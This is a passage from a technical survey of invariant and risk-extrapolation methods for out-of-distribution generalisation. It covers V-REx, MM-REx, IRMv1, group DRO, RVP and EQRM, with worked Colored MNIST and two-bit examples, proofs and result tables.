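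The last row describes an impossible environment, in which the colour matches the label with a probability of −10%. Krueger and colleagues call such objects quasidistributions. They give an example with two binary inputs and four training environments, where the probability that $X_1=1$ is 0.4 or 0.6 and the probability that $X_2=1$ is 0.1 or 0.9. With $q_{\min}=-\tfrac12$, the extrapolated probabilities run from 0.2 to 0.8 for $X_1$ but from −0.7 to 1.7 for $X_2$. The method extrapolates furthest in the directions where the training environments differ most, and there it soon produces impossible distributions. Subtracting risks can also make the objective non-convex even if each risk is convex, and then the convergence guarantee that Sagawa and colleagues proved for group DRO no longer applies.

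Extrapolation can also keep a model from making confident predictions where the environments differ. In the three-environment example from the first section, the probability that $Y=1$ when $X=2$ is 0.2 in A and 0.8 in C. Extrapolation exaggerates this difference in both directions, so the safest prediction for $X=2$ is a probability of 0.5. IRM would also predict 0.5, while ERM would predict 0.4, the frequency in the pooled data from A, B and C.

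### The variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues found their second version, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f)=\sum_eR_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

The penalty strength $\beta$ runs from zero, which gives ERM when the environments are equally large, to infinity, where only equal risks are acceptable. The variance is half the mean squared difference between all pairs of risks:

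$$\frac1{2m^2}\sum_i\sum_j(R_i-R_j)^2=\frac1m\sum_iR_i^2-\Big(\frac1m\sum_iR_i\Big)^2=\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

This follows from expanding the square into $R_i^2+R_j^2-2R_iR_j$. Over all pairs, $R_i^2$ and $R_j^2$ each average to the mean of the squared risks, and $R_iR_j$ averages to the square of the mean risk.

With two environments, V-REx and MM-REx differ only in how they measure the gap between the risks. V-REx penalises $\tfrac14(R_1-R_2)^2$, whereas MM-REx minimises the average risk plus $(\tfrac12-q_{\min})\,|R_1-R_2|$. The gradient of the squared gap shrinks smoothly as the risks approach each other, while the gradient of the absolute gap changes direction abruptly when they cross. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the smoother gradient explains why V-REx did better in their experiments.

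V-REx has negative weights too, although its formula does not show them. Differentiating it shows that each training step follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the risks, in which environment $e$ has the weight

$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e-\bar R\big)$$

This weight is negative for any environment whose risk is more than $m/(2\beta)$ below the average, so training pushes that environment's risk up. With two environments and $\beta=100$, a gap of just over 0.02 between the risks is enough to make the weight negative for the lower-risk environment.

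In Colored MNIST, a network cannot give up colour without doing worse in its easiest training environment, the second, where the colour rule has an error rate of only 10%. Krueger and colleagues plotted the accuracy and risk of networks trained with different penalty strengths, over environments with different colour correlations. The network with $\beta=100$ had the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would have chosen it. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made performance more even across environments, as the networks relied less on colour and more on shape.

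The table of weights explains why equal training risks are so powerful here. For any fixed predictor, the risk is a linear function of the distribution, so in the test environment it is

$$8R_1-7R_2=R_1+7(R_1-R_2)$$

If a predictor's two training risks are equal, its test risk equals them too. It must also have that risk in the environment with weights 4 and −3, where each colour is equally likely whatever the label and the best possible rule uses shape alone. No predictor with equal risks can therefore have lower risk than the shape rule, and V-REx with unlimited data and an infinite penalty would select the shape rule.

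By the same equation, a gap of 0.01 between the training risks adds 0.07 to the test risk, and errors in estimating the two training risks grow similarly. The argument also requires the new environment to be an affine combination of the training environments, meaning one whose weights sum to one. It would not cover an environment with a third ink colour that never appeared in training.

A model can have equal risks in every environment and still be useless, for example if it gives every image a 50% probability. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, tested whether equal risks are enough by training networks on Colored MNIST to reach a preset risk in both training environments, with no reward for going lower. The networks did not use shape. At one stage of training they predicted the label from the colour, and later they made the opposite prediction for each colour.

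### When equal risk identifies the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about predictors that have the lowest risk among those whose risk is exactly equal in every environment. Theorem 1 assumes squared loss and a linear structural equation model with Gaussian noise. The target follows $Y\leftarrow\gamma\cdot X+\varepsilon$, where the coefficients $\gamma$ are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of $Y$. If the environments include three interventions on each input, each setting it to a different constant, the learned coefficients equal $\gamma$.

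The proof supposes that some learned coefficients $b$ are wrong and writes $a=\gamma-b$ for the errors. The residual of the predictor is then $a\cdot X+\varepsilon$. Among the inputs with a non-zero error, choose an $X_j$ that does not influence any of the others, directly or indirectly. Let $S$ be the part of the residual that does not involve $X_j$. An intervention that sets $X_j$ to a constant $x$ leaves $S$ unchanged, so the risk is

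$$\mathbb E\big[(a_jx+S)^2\big]=a_j^2x^2+2a_j\,\mathbb E[S]\,x+\mathbb E[S^2]$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, which can take the same value at no more than two points. Three different constants therefore cannot all give the same risk, so $a_j$ must be zero. The number of environments required grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but few real datasets include three controlled interventions on every variable.

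Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, weaken this requirement by relying more on minimising risk. The causal predictor also has equal risks across environments, so the learned predictor's common risk cannot be higher than the causal one's. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and that $X_1$ has mean zero. In an environment that sets $X_2$ to a constant $z\ne0$, the learned predictor's risk exceeds the causal one's by $a_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1)+a_2^2z^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the errors in its coefficients. Because this excess cannot be positive, both errors must be zero, so a single intervention on the effect $X_2$ is enough to recover the causal predictor.

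The argument that one intervention per input suffices in general leaves out the correlation between the noise in $Y$ and the remaining effects of $Y$. Two effects are enough for a counterexample. Let $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, and let $X_2$ and $X_3$ each equal $Y$ plus their own noise, with $X_1$ and all the noise terms independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor $\tfrac57X_1+\tfrac37X_2+\tfrac37X_3$ has a risk of $\tfrac57$ in the undisturbed environment and in each of the three environments that set one input to 1. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in all four, so REx would choose the wrong predictor. ICP could tell them apart, because setting $X_3$ to 1 shifts the average residual of the wrong predictor from 0 to $-\tfrac37$. Comparing only the risk in each environment takes little computation and works with any network, but it discards information such as this shift.

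Theorem 2 allows any form of relation and predictor. It assumes that the predictor outputs a distribution over $Y$ and that the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, so only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Among predictors with equal risk under all possible interventions on the inputs, the one with the lowest risk is the causal mechanism of $Y$. This is because any other predictor gives a different distribution for some input $x$, and its risk is higher than the mechanism's in the environment that sets the inputs to $x$. Krueger and colleagues offer the theorem only as an insight into the principle, since it requires infinitely many environments. Even with all of them, ERM would not generally find the mechanism, because its solution depends on how much data each environment contributes.

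Both theorems assume that the inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$ and that the environments come from interventions on the inputs, not on $Y$. They also assume that **the irreducible error is the same in every environment**. If $Y$ is noisier in one hospital than in another, this assumption fails, so the causal predictor has unequal risks and V-REx penalises it. A later section describes what the method learns instead. Pure covariate shift can have the same effect if $Y$ is harder to predict from some inputs than from others, as in environments A and B in the first section. Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption because a quarter of the labels are random in every environment.

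Unequal difficulty matters from the start of training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), a theoretical comparison of these penalties, gives an expansion for a small model that has learned nothing yet. In that expansion, if the model has the same risk in every environment, the V-REx penalty has no leading-order effect on whether it picks up a feature. If the starting risks differ, the penalty favours features that predict best where the starting risk is high.

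### Standard deviations and quantiles

Risk variance penalisation (RVP), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, replaces the variance with the standard deviation $s$ of the training risks:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}(f)=\bar R(f)+\lambda\,s(f)$$

With two environments, $s$ is half the absolute gap between their risks, so this is exactly MM-REx with $\lambda=1-2q_{\min}$. With more environments, Xie and colleagues show that the MM-REx objective still equals the average risk plus a multiple of $s$, but the multiple depends on the predictor, so the equivalence is looser than they suggest. RVP protects against all weights that sum to one and lie within a fixed distance of equal weights. These weights form a ball, whereas those in MM-REx form an enlarged version of the triangle (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) of ordinary mixtures.

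The standard deviation has the same units as the risk, which makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret than $\beta$. Xie and colleagues suggest $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt m$. If the training environments are a large random sample, a fixed predictor's RVP objective exceeds its average risk over all environments with a probability of about 97.5%. This guarantee is modest because it covers the average environment rather than the worst, and three or four training environments are not a large sample. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RVP with this setting reached 87.4% accuracy when the paintings were the new environment, against 87.2% for group DRO and 86.6% for ERM. The standard deviations over ten runs were between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so these differences may be due to chance.

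Quantile risk minimisation, from Eastwood and colleagues, also treats environments as random draws. Each predictor then has a distribution of risks, and the method minimises its $\alpha$-quantile, the level that the risk in a new environment stays below with probability $\alpha$. The median corresponds to $\alpha=0.5$ and the worst case to $\alpha=1$. A handful of training risks says little about the upper tail, so the practical version, EQRM, smooths them into a continuous distribution that extends beyond the largest one. If that distribution is Gaussian, the objective becomes

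$$\bar R(f)+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,s(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is RVP again, apart from a small difference in how they estimate $s$. For $\alpha=0.975$ the multiplier is 1.96, without the division by $\sqrt m$, because the quantile refers to a single new environment and not to the average of all.

For a given predictor, the objective also matches V-REx (divided by $m$) when $\beta=m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/s$. If $\beta$ is constant, the equivalent $\alpha$ therefore falls as training brings the risks together, which makes V-REx less cautious. With two environments and $\beta=100$, $\alpha$ is 0.99 when $s=0.05$ but only 0.69 when $s=0.01$.

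The quantile can be taken literally only when there are many training environments and they resemble the future ones. Eastwood and colleagues trained on animal pictures from 243 camera traps, with each camera as an environment. At new cameras, the 90th percentile of the risk was 1.81 with EQRM at $\alpha=0.9$, compared with 2.73 with ERM.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses versions of V-REx, IRM and group DRO to search for directions inside a language model that represent a concept. Its group DRO version penalises the gap between the worst and the average loss. Adding this penalty to the average loss with a coefficient above 1 gives the MM-REx objective, including its negative weights.

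### Results on Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues used the network and settings of Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. Eastwood and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own settings, starting each method once from random weights and once from a network they had first trained for a while with ERM. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Krueger and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues, random start | Eastwood and colleagues, ERM start |
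|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 68.7 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| IRM | 66.9 | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| MM-REx | 66.1 | – | – |
| EQRM | – | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| Group DRO | 22.3 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| ERM | 17.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.0 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

The invariance methods score close to a network given no colour information, and group DRO does not. V-REx and IRM differ by 1.8 points in the first column, which is less than the ±2.5 margin that Krueger and colleagues give for IRM. They warn that these scores come from tuning on the test set. Choosing settings by how well they work in the environment with reversed colours defeats the purpose of domain generalisation. The scores show that suitable settings exist, but not that a user with only the training environments would find them.

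The most sensitive setting is when the penalty becomes strong. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned any useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction. If it becomes strong after the network has begun to memorise the training images, all the risks approach zero and so does their variance. In the later experiment, V-REx's results from the two starting points differed by more than 16 points, which fits this account. Krueger and colleagues propose raising the penalty when accuracy on held-out training data begins to fall behind accuracy on the data used for fitting, which can be measured without the test environment. They derived this rule from training runs on Colored MNIST and had not yet tested it on another task.

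## What each penalty selects when the data are clean

Scores on Colored MNIST depend on tuning and the course of training, as well as on which predictor minimises each objective. In the two-bit version of the task, we can work out that predictor by hand, so tuning and training don't affect the result. The data are clean in the sense that shape gives the wrong label equally often in every environment. Later sections drop that assumption, one of them by adding input noise to this same example.

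### Two bits and two conditions

Kamath and colleagues code the label $Y$, the shape $S$ and the colour $C$ as $+1$ or $-1$. As in section 2, shape has an error rate of 10% everywhere, while colour has error rates of 20% and 25% in training and 90% at test. The predictor is linear, $f=uS+vC$, and the loss is half the squared error.

The average of $SY$ is 0.8 in every environment. Let $b_e$ be the average of $CY$, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training and −0.8 at test. Shape and colour err independently, so the average of $SC$ is $0.8\,b_e$, and the risk is

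$$R_e=\tfrac12(1+u^2+v^2)-0.8u-b_e\,v(1-0.8u)$$

With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 accepts a predictor only if rescaling it would not lower the risk in any training environment:

$$u^2+v^2+1.6\,b_e\,uv=0.8u+b_e\,v$$

Subtracting one environment's version of this equation from the other's leaves $v(1.6u-1)=0$, so either $v=0$ or $u=0.625$. If $v=0$, then $u$ must be 0 or 0.8. If $u=0.625$, then $v^2=0.109$, so $v$ is about $\pm0.33$.

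V-REx with an unlimited penalty requires the two risks to be equal. The risks differ only in the term with $b_e$, so this means $v(1-0.8u)=0$, which holds if $v=0$ or $u=1.25$. If $v=0$, the lowest risk is 0.18, at $u=0.8$. If $u=1.25$, the risk is $0.281+\tfrac12v^2$, which is always above 0.18.

| Predictor | u (shape) | v (colour) | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
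|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shape only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shape plus colour | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.38 |
| Shape minus colour | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.12 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.30 |

The first four rows satisfy the IRMv1 condition. IRMv1 chooses the one with the lowest training loss, shape plus colour, and V-REx chooses shape only. At test, IRMv1 therefore does worse than ERM and V-REx does better. (Kamath and colleagues print a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor they report has a loss of 0.30.)

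In every row but the first, shape has the larger weight, so the sign of the prediction follows shape and the error rate is 10% in every environment. These predictors differ in confidence but not in accuracy. In the test environment, the two bits disagree in 82% of cases, and when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the average label is 0.98 but the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.29.

The result for V-REx requires shape to be equally reliable in both training environments. It does not depend on the 10% error rate or on the predictor being linear, because the argument from section 3 about an environment with uninformative colour applies to any predictor.

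### A zero gradient without invariance

The original form of IRM rejects the predictor that uses colour. This predictor takes four values, one for each combination of the shape and colour bits, so IRM would accept it only if the average label at each value were the same in both environments. When both bits are $+1$, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, and the predictor outputs 0.956. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the averages are 0.385 and 0.500, and the output is 0.294. The predictor is therefore overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree. These two errors cancel exactly in the single equation that IRMv1 checks for each environment.

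Collecting more environments does not help, because the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is a linear function of colour's error rate. If the derivative is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them. The predictor therefore has zero penalty in every environment of this family, including the one where it does badly. IRMv1 still selects it as long as colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%.

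Kamath and colleagues credit Léon Bottou, one of the authors of IRM, with the calculation that shows when such solutions exist. If $a$ is the average of $SY$, the extra solutions have

$$u=\frac1{2a},\qquad v=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac1{4a^2}}$$

and the square root is real only if shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In the original Colored MNIST shape is wrong 25% of the time, so the extra solutions do not exist and IRMv1 selects shape. The benchmark that introduced the method could not have revealed this flaw. With the logistic loss the range is narrower, and the failure appears when shape is wrong less than 7.7% of the time.

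The problem is weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared loss. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. When they changed the error rates to those of the two-bit example, the two methods did about equally well, although IRMv1 should do worse according to the calculation. IRMv1 fell behind more visibly in a network with separate branches for shape and colour, mainly when colour was the invariant feature. Presumably the ordinary network does not reach the global minimum that the calculation assumes.

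### When the original form of IRM also goes wrong

Replacing the scalar classifier with an unrestricted one would fix the two-bit example, but IRM can still choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. In a second construction by Kamath and colleagues, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of $Y$ is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. A parameter $\theta$, between −1/6 and 1/3, controls how often $X_2$ is zero. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$.

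If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches 1/3, the loss of that predictor rises to 0.50, which is the loss of always predicting zero. V-REx with a strong penalty would reject $0.3X_2$ if $\theta$ differs between the training environments, because the predictor's risk then differs too. Penalising changes in risk is useful here, but it can also lead V-REx to reject a good predictor, as the next section shows.

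Sampling error is a problem for both methods. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To imitate a finite sample, they changed the rates slightly, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for shape and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for colour. With the exact rates, the scalar version of IRM finds the shape predictor. With the altered rates, it finds only the zero predictor. IRMv1 behaves similarly on both sets of rates while the penalty is small, but as the penalty grows, it jumps to the zero predictor on the altered set.

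Requiring exactly equal risks is just as fragile. With the altered rates, only two linear predictors have the same risk in all three environments. One is the zero predictor, with a loss of 0.5, and the other has weights of about 2.0 on shape and 1.4 on colour and a loss of about 2.5. V-REx with an unlimited penalty would therefore also choose zero. Both penalties must be strong enough to suppress colour but weak enough to tolerate sampling error in shape.

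### Many spurious features at once

Two environments were enough to identify colour as spurious because only one quantity varied. Kamath and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. Almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant in IRM's original sense, provided the probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of the environment's parameters. The proof does not cover continuous features, and the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows what can happen with those.

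In that model, the observed input is an invertible function of invariant features $Z_c$ and varying features $Z_e$. In environment $e$ they follow

$$Z_c\sim N(Y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad Z_e\sim N(Y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same everywhere but $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. As section 2 explained, IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments to rule out the $d_e$ varying features, because with $d_e$ or fewer a learner can combine them into a single number that passes its test. If this number is $p\cdot Z_e$, with a vector $p$ of length one, its best coefficient in a logistic classifier is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. The test therefore gives one linear equation per environment, since $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ must have the same value in all of them.

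The damage below this threshold can be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor built only from varying features can have a lower training error rate than the best predictor built from invariant ones. This happens when the combination of varying features separates the classes better than all the invariant features together. In their simulations, it stops happening only when the number of environments approaches the number of varying features minus the number of invariant ones.

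The equation for V-REx is slightly different because the error rate of a classifier that uses the sign of $p\cdot Z_e$ depends on $p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e$, with the standard deviation in the denominator instead of the variance. There is again one linear equation per environment, so a spurious combination with equal error rates can exist when there are up to $d_e$ environments. If $\sigma_e$ is the same in every environment, the two equations coincide. The predictor that adds the spurious combination to the invariant features then also has equal risks, and V-REx selects it over the invariant predictor at every penalty strength. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend only the failure result to V-REx and give no matching guarantee for more than $d_e$ environments.

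Nonlinear networks face the additional problem of the near-optimal impostor that section 2 described. Its construction uses a fact about Gaussian features in high dimensions, that nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from their mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball slightly larger than that distance around each training mean and around its mirror image for the other label. Inside the balls the predictor uses only invariant features, and outside them it uses the ERM solution. If the squared radius is $\epsilon$ times the typical squared distance, the fraction of training inputs outside the balls is at most

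$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

With 1,000 varying features and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p_\epsilon$ is about one input in 37 trillion. The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, up to factors that depend on the dimension and the means. The variance of the error rates, which V-REx would penalise, is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$. Both are too small to detect with any realistic sample or penalty strength. In a new environment whose mean lies far from all the balls, almost every input falls outside them. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

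So V-REx does better than IRMv1 in the two-bit example only because IRMv1 tests invariance weakly. When there are too few environments or the function class is too flexible, invariance itself can fail to distinguish good features from bad ones, and V-REx then offers no general protection either.

### Repairs

The simplest way to fix the two-bit example is to require both zero gradient and equal risk. Zero gradient allows the four solutions in the table, and equal risk rules out the two that use colour. This leaves the zero and shape-only solutions, the same two that the original form of IRM allows. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) takes this approach, adding the V-REx condition to IRMv1 and analysing the result on the same family of two-bit environments. In the example here, equal risk alone would be enough.

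*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) reverses IRM's condition by requiring the average prediction for a given label, rather than the average label for a given prediction, to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example, the average prediction when $Y=1$ is $0.8u+b_e\,v$, which is equal in both training environments only if $v=0$. The condition removes colour in one step because it directly compares colour's relation to the label across environments, and errors at different values of the prediction cannot cancel. However, it can also reject an invariant feature whose distribution given the label changes. If $X$ causes $Y$ and an environment widens the spread of $X$, the average of $X$ for a given $Y$ usually changes.

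A different failure arises when the invariant features determine the label perfectly. Suppose a continuous shape feature $s$ lies between 1 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −1 for the other, and colour $c$ is $\pm1$. The rule "sign of $s+\tfrac12c$" classifies every training example correctly, however colour correlates with the label. As we multiply $s+\tfrac12c$ by larger numbers, its logistic loss approaches zero in every environment, and so do the IRMv1 gradient and the variance of the risks. Neither penalty therefore discourages the use of colour. The rule would fail in an environment where $c$ takes the values $\pm10$.

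*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja et al., 2021) addresses this case by adding a preference for representations that carry less information. Among predictors that satisfy the IRM condition and have a low enough risk, the method selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its value is. This favours dropping colour when shape is sufficient. Because entropy is hard to estimate, the practical version penalises the variance of the representation instead.

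In the two-bit example, the two versions behave differently if we apply them to the predictor's output. The shape predictor takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, while the IRMv1 solution takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.86 bits. A moderate entropy penalty, between about 0.02 and 0.32 per bit, therefore selects shape. A variance penalty cannot do so at any strength. At every solution with zero gradient, the average risk is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(f)$, so adding $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$ gives

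$$\tfrac12+(\gamma-\tfrac12)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Below $\gamma=\tfrac12$ the solution with the largest variance wins, which is shape plus colour, and above it the zero predictor wins.

Some later variants keep the IRMv1 gradient but change how the penalty uses it. Total-variation versions of IRM penalise its absolute size instead of its square, and one can also extrapolate the gradient penalties across environments as REx extrapolates the risks. These changes may make training more stable or protect against a wider range of environments, but they cannot remove the colour solution from the two-bit example, because the gradient at that solution is exactly zero in every environment.

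### How strong the penalty should be

All the solutions so far assume an infinitely strong penalty. Real training uses a finite one, and in the two-bit example we can track how the V-REx solution changes as the penalty strength $\beta$ grows.

| β | Weight on colour | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.246 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.229 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.157 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.19 |
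| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

The required values are large because the two training risks of the ERM solution differ by only 0.011, which makes their variance about 0.00003. The weight on colour never reaches zero because the variance is proportional to $v^2$ when $v$ is small, so it is flat at $v=0$, whereas the average risk has a slope there. A small enough weight on colour therefore always reduces the risk by more than it adds to the penalty. For IRMv1, Kamath and colleagues find that the weight on colour instead rises from 0.246 towards 0.331 as the penalty increases.

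Wang, He and Cui develop this kind of analysis in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. Their reasoning is that a successful method leaves only a small weight on the spurious feature, so the behaviour of the objective near zero should predict what happens. They study a small two-layer model in which the weight on a feature is a product $v=gh$ of two trainable numbers, each subject to weight decay of strength $\mu$ (a penalty on its square). If $c_e$ is the average of $XY$ for a feature $X$ and $q_e$ is the average of $X^2$, the risk is

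$$R_e=\text{constant}-c_e\,v+\tfrac12q_e\,v^2$$

The term that drives learning, $-c_e\,gh$, is of second order in $g$ and $h$, and so is the weight decay. If a predictor that outputs zero has the same risk in every environment, the variance of the risks begins with $\mathrm{Var}(c_e)\,g^2h^2$, which is of fourth order. For very small $g$ and $h$ the second-order terms dominate, so the V-REx penalty cannot prevent the model from picking up the feature. It only limits the final weight. When V-REx adds $\lambda$ times the variance to the average risk, this weight is approximately

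$$|v|\approx\frac{|\bar c|-\mu}{\bar q+2\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(c_e)}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar q$ are averages over environments and $|\bar c|$ exceeds $\mu$. The weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but is positive at every finite strength. A method that matches the average representation across environments works differently, because its penalty is proportional to $g^2$. This is of second order, so it can remove the feature completely at a finite strength.

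IRMv1 also starts at fourth order, but its next terms have a larger effect:

$$\text{average of }(q_ev^2-c_ev)^2=\overline{c_e^2}\,v^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,v^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,v^4$$

For the colour bit alone, with $c_e=0.6$ and $0.5$ and $q_e=1$, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0059 at $v=0.275$ but only 0.0008 at $v=0.55$, which is close to the best coefficient in both environments. The penalty peaks between $v=0$ and $v=0.55$, and a model that has already learned colour starts beyond the peak, where the penalty is low. A moderate penalty weight may keep the coefficient there, while a much larger one may drop it suddenly to zero. This is why the analysis predicts that the path can be non-monotonic. The V-REx penalty for the same feature is $0.0025\,v^2$, which rises steadily from zero.

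The leading terms also affect stable features differently. If $c_e$ is the same in every environment, its variance is zero and the leading V-REx term does not penalise the feature. The leading IRMv1 term contains the average of $c_e^2$, which is positive for any useful feature, so it also penalises a small weight on a stable feature. This explains more precisely why a strong early penalty can stop a network from learning anything. A later section covers the timing of the penalty.

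Wang, He and Cui tested the predictions on artificial data from four environments, with one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features. The spurious feature's relation to the label was reversed at test time. As the penalty strength increased, V-REx gradually shrank the weight on the spurious feature, with a slight deviation at high strengths, while under IRMv1 the weight followed a non-monotonic path. The same broad patterns appeared in networks with one, two and three hidden layers, but at different penalty strengths, so the theory predicts the shape of the path better than the strength to use.

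The penalties also damaged the stable feature earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. In a small sample, a stable feature appears to vary between environments, and the penalty acts on that apparent variation. Wang, He and Cui measured this effect for the method that matches average representations. The true variation of the stable feature was zero, but the estimate was 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.0005 with 8,192. At a penalty strength of 100, the smaller sample therefore put an extra 2.86 of weight decay on the stable feature, compared with an intended 0.2.

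We can make the same estimate for V-REx in the two-bit example. The true variance of $b_e$, colour's relation to the label, is 0.0025. With 256 examples per environment, sampling error alone gives shape an apparent variance of about 0.0007 on average, more than a quarter as much. With 8,192 examples, that apparent variance falls to about 0.00002. A penalty strong enough to suppress colour would also weaken shape noticeably with 256 examples per environment, but hardly at all with 8,192.

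Wang, He and Cui also ran an experiment on MNIST digits, with 25% of the labels flipped and a bright patch in the corner as the spurious feature. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The patch alone had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 in the training environments and 0.15 at test. The label flips limit a rule based only on the digit to an AUC of 0.75. In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images with the same flips, so only the patch differed. In the other, each environment had its own images, matched for digit and number of flips.

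| | Same images: ERM | Same images: V-REx | Different images: ERM | Different images: V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the patch, relative to ERM | 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.088 |
| AUC for the true digit class | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| AUC at test | 0.215 | 0.735 | 0.217 | 0.545 |

The V-REx penalty strengths were 30,000 in the first version and 1,000 in the second. Both came from a scan over many strengths and were chosen without a rule based on training data. In the first version, where the environments had identical images, V-REx nearly reached the ceiling, while IRMv1 damaged the digit features earlier in its scan. In the second, where the images differed, the test AUC of V-REx ranged from 0.505 to 0.637 over five training runs, and the strengths that suppressed the patch overlapped with those that harmed digit recognition. Each environment in the second version also had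 a quarter as many training images (10,840 instead of 43,370), so the experiment does not separate the effect of sample size from the effect of using different images. Most real applications resemble the second version, since two hospitals rarely have the same patients.

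## Covariate shift and the distribution of a model's errors

In the examples so far, a feature's relation to the label changed between environments. Under pure covariate shift this does not happen: $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed and only $P(X)$ changes. IRM then has nothing to correct. If the representation is the raw input, $\Phi(x)=x$, the invariance condition from section 2 becomes

$$\mathbb E_e[Y\mid X=x]=\mathbb E_{e'}[Y\mid X=x]$$

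and this holds by assumption for every $x$ that occurs in both environments. The average of $Y$ given the whole input is therefore an admissible predictor. For squared loss and cross-entropy it also has the lowest possible risk in every environment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, IRM and ERM therefore arrive at the same predictor. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* concludes that a method which only promotes invariance should not be expected to improve on ERM here, and notes that Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this limit themselves.

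V-REx can also agree with ERM. Take the linear model from section 1, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Keep the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$ at variance 1 and let only the variance $s$ of $X_1$ differ between environments. The predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$ then has the risk

$$(b_1+b_2-1)^2\,s+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2$$

As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out, this stays constant only if $b_1+b_2=1$. Minimising the rest gives $b_1=b_2=\tfrac12$, which is also the solution of ERM and IRM. All three methods use $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, so all three would fail if somebody later intervened on it, and this weakness can't be detected from variation in the cause alone.

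### How much data each method needs

With a finite sample the two methods could still differ, because IRM has to estimate a gradient penalty as well as a risk. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how many examples each needs. They assume a finite set of $H$ candidate predictors that contains the true conditional mean, and environments whose inputs all cover the same region. The loss is squared error, bounded by $L$, and its derivative with respect to IRMv1's dummy scale is bounded in absolute value by $L'$. Their version of IRM minimises the average loss among the candidates whose estimated penalty is at most $\epsilon$.

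With probability at least $1-\delta$, a method's predictor has a risk within $\nu$ of the lowest possible if the total number of examples exceeds

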